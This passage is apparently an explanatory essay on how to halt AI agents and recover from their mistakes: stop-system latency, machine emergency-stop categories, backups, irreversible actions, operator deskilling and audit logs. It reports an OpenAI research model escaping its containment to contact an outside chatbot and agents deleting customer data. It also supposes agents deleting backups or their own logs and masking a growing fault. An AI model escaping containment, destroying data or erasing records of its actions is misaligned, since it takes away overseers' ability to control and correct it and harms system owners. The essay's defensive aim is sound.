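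Revoking a credential doesn't always work immediately, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. Stopping programs on the utility's server also won't cancel a deletion request that a cloud provider has already accepted.

### The time from alert to halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company contains its most capable models, partly through a central stop system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that work pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

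The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. A working 35-second stop would have ended the run within about 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem.

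OpenAI's targets from August allow longer than that. TechSpot reported that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and to pause the work if staff could not rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. A limit of about an hour is useful against harm that builds up slowly, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Even in 35 seconds, an agent working at the speed of the one that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes could delete about 14,000.

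Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not agents on customers' computers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Shutting down a model would stop its output everywhere at once, but a script the agent had already scheduled at the water utility would still run at 2 a.m.

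### Emergency stops on machines

The emergency stop button on a factory machine works even if the machine's normal controller has frozen or is giving the wrong commands. In the simplest design, pressing it opens a circuit, which makes switches cut power to the motor without involving the controller. Typing "stop" to an agent, by contrast, relies on the model to read the message and comply. An agent's stop control should therefore run from a different account from the agent's, preferably on another machine.

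The European Union's 2023 regulation on machinery requires most machines to have an emergency stop that is available in every operating mode. Releasing the button may allow a restart but must not cause one. Applied to servers, this rule would prohibit the automatic restarts that are common there. Where machines work together, the stop must also cover any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The regulation exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk, and it requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards rather than replace them.

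Cutting the power immediately is not always the safest way to stop. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, in which engineers from several equipment makers answer a reader's question, describes three categories:

- A category 0 stop removes power at once, and the machine coasts to a halt.
- A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power, then removes the power.
- A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on.

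A category 1 stop is better for a heavy flywheel, which could spin dangerously for a long time after a category 0 stop. A category 2 stop is unsuitable for emergencies because the machine could start again with no further safeguard. A paused agent that still has working credentials poses much the same risk.

### Stopping halfway

Ending an agent's programs instantly is like a category 0 stop, and it can leave a job in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it would. Suppose the agent is migrating pump readings to a redesigned database table. It has switched the recording program to the new table and is now copying the old readings across. If the technician stops it when the copying is 40 percent done, new readings will be in one table and most of the history in the other. The operators' screens may then show a gap, or no history at all.

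Databases offer some protection through transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. PostgreSQL can include most changes to a table's structure in a transaction, but MySQL makes most such changes permanent one at a time. Neither can include a separate program's settings in a transaction, such as which table the recorder uses.

For an agent, the equivalent of a category 1 stop would block all new tool calls at once, give the current step a minute to finish or reverse itself, and then revoke the credentials and end every process. A minute is too long if the agent is sending private files to a stranger, so the owner should decide in advance which kind of stop applies to which problem. Reversing a change in a hurry is also risky. Knight Capital spread a fault to its working servers by removing new code from them.

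### Snapshots, backups and two measures of recovery

Version control, such as Git, lets a programmer restore yesterday's copy of one file without changing the others. It suits code and settings better than a database that changes every second. For such a database, an administrator can take a snapshot, which preserves the state of a whole disk at one moment. Many snapshot systems take only seconds because they copy almost nothing at first, leaving the existing data in place and writing later changes elsewhere. But a snapshot is often stored on the same equipment as the original, so one equipment failure can destroy both. A backup is a separate copy, ideally on another machine.

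Administrators plan recovery with two measures. The recovery point objective is how much recent work the owner is willing to lose, expressed as time. The recovery time objective is how long the owner can wait for the system to work again.

Suppose the utility's server records 200 sensors every ten seconds, or 72,000 readings an hour, and takes a snapshot every hour on the hour. If the agent deletes the readings at 2:50 a.m., the newest snapshot is from 2:00, so the utility loses 50 minutes of data, or 60,000 readings. The most it could lose is just under an hour of data, and if mistakes are equally likely at any minute, the average loss is half an hour.

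Recovery time depends on where the saved copy is stored. Returning to a snapshot on the same disk may take minutes. Copying two terabytes from a backup at 200 megabytes a second takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes, not counting the time needed to check the result.

Recoveries often fall short of the plan, and the only way to know that a backup works is to restore from it. After a GitLab engineer deleted the wrong database in 2017, the company discovered that its regular database backups had been failing unnoticed. It lost only six hours of changes because an engineer happened to have taken a snapshot by hand that day, but restoring the service took about 18 hours.

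The one-hour limit also depends on somebody noticing the damage soon. If the agent converts some readings to the wrong units on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, restoring the last snapshot from before the mistake would also discard four days of good readings. If the utility keeps hourly snapshots for only 48 hours, that snapshot will already be gone. It should keep some older copies, even though restoring one would lose more of the recent work.

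### When the agent can reach the backups

All of these figures hold only if the agent does not alter or delete the snapshots. If its credentials allow it to delete them, the utility could lose everything since the newest copy that the agent cannot alter. With hourly snapshots that the agent can delete and one monthly copy that it cannot, the worst-case loss rises from an hour of readings to about 30 days, or roughly 52 million readings. Taking snapshots every minute would not reduce that loss. PocketOS was in this position until its cloud provider produced a copy from another site.

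The safest arrangement is for the backup machine to fetch the copies itself, through an account that can only read files on the server. The server then holds no password for the backup machine, so an agent with full control of the server can't use one to alter or delete the backups. The agent could still corrupt the readings before the next copy is made, which is another reason to keep old copies.

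### Actions that no backup reverses

A backup restores data on the owner's own machines. It does nothing about effects elsewhere:

- A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, whatever happens to the sender's copy.
- The owner can replace a leaked password, but not a leaked medical history.
- A bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but only if the money is still there.
- Restoring a pump's settings does not repair a pump that ran dry.
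- Readings that the server never recorded, because the agent had stopped the recording program, are not in any copy.

Restoring data can even cause a system to repeat an action it has already taken. If the utility's billing system pays a supplier at 2:30 and staff then restore the 2:00 snapshot, the database no longer has a record of the payment, and the system may pay again. Staff have to compare the restored records with the bank's before they switch the system back on.

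A delay can make some of these actions reversible. If the mail server holds an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, a person or program checking the queue can cancel one. This doesn't help with an agent whose job is to respond immediately.

### Why taking over is harder than doing the job

While staff repair the damage, someone may have to do the agent's work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this tends to go badly. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. People also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they have had less practice because of the automation.

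Bainbridge distinguished the skill of controlling a process from knowledge of its present state. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, but one who has only watched the automation for a long time may overcorrect, then be unable to tell whether the resulting swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge of the present state takes time to build, so operators in manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A technician called at night because an agent has stopped without finishing its task starts without this knowledge, and the agent may have changed the server's settings since the technician last looked.

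Watching the automation more closely is not a realistic remedy. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Automation bias makes this worse.

### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the normal protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the nose is too high relative to the airflow. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), which quotes the French investigators, notes that the captain had left the cockpit shortly before, leaving two copilots at the controls.

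Neither copilot on Air France Flight 447 had trained in flying the jet by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flying range. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The investigators' report, as quoted by *Flying*, describes a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". The aircraft went from cruising to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, the Flight Safety Foundation reports, and all 228 people on board died.

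The airspeed readings had returned to normal after about a minute. If the crew had held the nose and engine power steady until then, the flight would probably have continued safely. To do that, they had to recognise an unfamiliar fault within seconds, at night, among a burst of alarms, although Bainbridge had written 26 years earlier that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct thing to do.

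Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so a sudden handover does not always end in disaster. But their success did not make up for the training that the Flight 447 crew lacked, and an owner who relies on manual control as a fallback has to plan for the people who will be on duty.

### Measured loss of skill

Bainbridge argued mostly from observation and earlier studies of process operators. Later experiments give more detail. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

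In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

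That is a large drop in a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. But the study had no comparison group, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

Bainbridge also worried that later operators might never acquire the skill, because the first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned before it was automated. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz soon afterwards, and those without one averaged 67 percent.

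None of these studies tested system administrators who supervise agents. If the results carry over, a technician will probably remember how to delete a file or restart a program but be slower to work out which file or program is causing the problem. A written list of commands also helps least with that diagnosis.

### A handover that people can manage

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. At the utility, a technician could do the agent's work one night a month with the agent switched off, and occasionally practise stopping it and restoring a backup on a spare server. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely get to practise on real faults. The practice may therefore be worth the money even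 when the agent is doing well and practice looks unnecessary.

The alert also has to come early enough for the technician to think and respond. If the disk is filling by one percentage point an hour, an alert at 90 percent leaves ten hours and one at 99 percent leaves one. Understanding the situation may take half an hour, and the technician still has to drive to the site, so the alert at 99 percent is nearly useless.

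An agent can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a broken program writes more logs every night and the agent deletes more to match, the disk looks fine each morning and nobody learns of the problem until the agent can't keep up. The utility should therefore receive an alert when the agent's workload changes, for example when it deletes twice as much as usual, and not only when the agent fails.

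Some failures happen too fast for a person to take over. Bainbridge argued that these need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### Logs that identify the agent

The person taking over needs to know what the agent changed, what is still running and what the agent was about to do. The agent can summarize this, but its summary may be wrong, so the person also needs a log kept by other software. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to keep such logs, and to block actions whenever the system that reviews those actions is unavailable.

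A log is much less useful if it records the agent's actions under a person's name. Linux can record each action in an audit log with the account that originally logged in, even if the program later switches to root. If the agent has its own login, a search for that account lists the agent's actions. If it runs inside the technician's session, the log attributes the deletion of the readings to the technician. Investigators would then have to guess from the timing which commands a person typed, and the technician might have trouble proving that the agent deleted the readings.

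Each log entry should give the time, the agent's account, the model version, the person who set the task, the exact command, who or what approved it, and the result. The EU's machinery regulation similarly requires that, in machines that can change their own behaviour, software-based safety systems be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and that the data remain available for a year. For a server, the log should go straight to another machine where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise an agent told to free disk space may delete the record of what it did along with other old logs.
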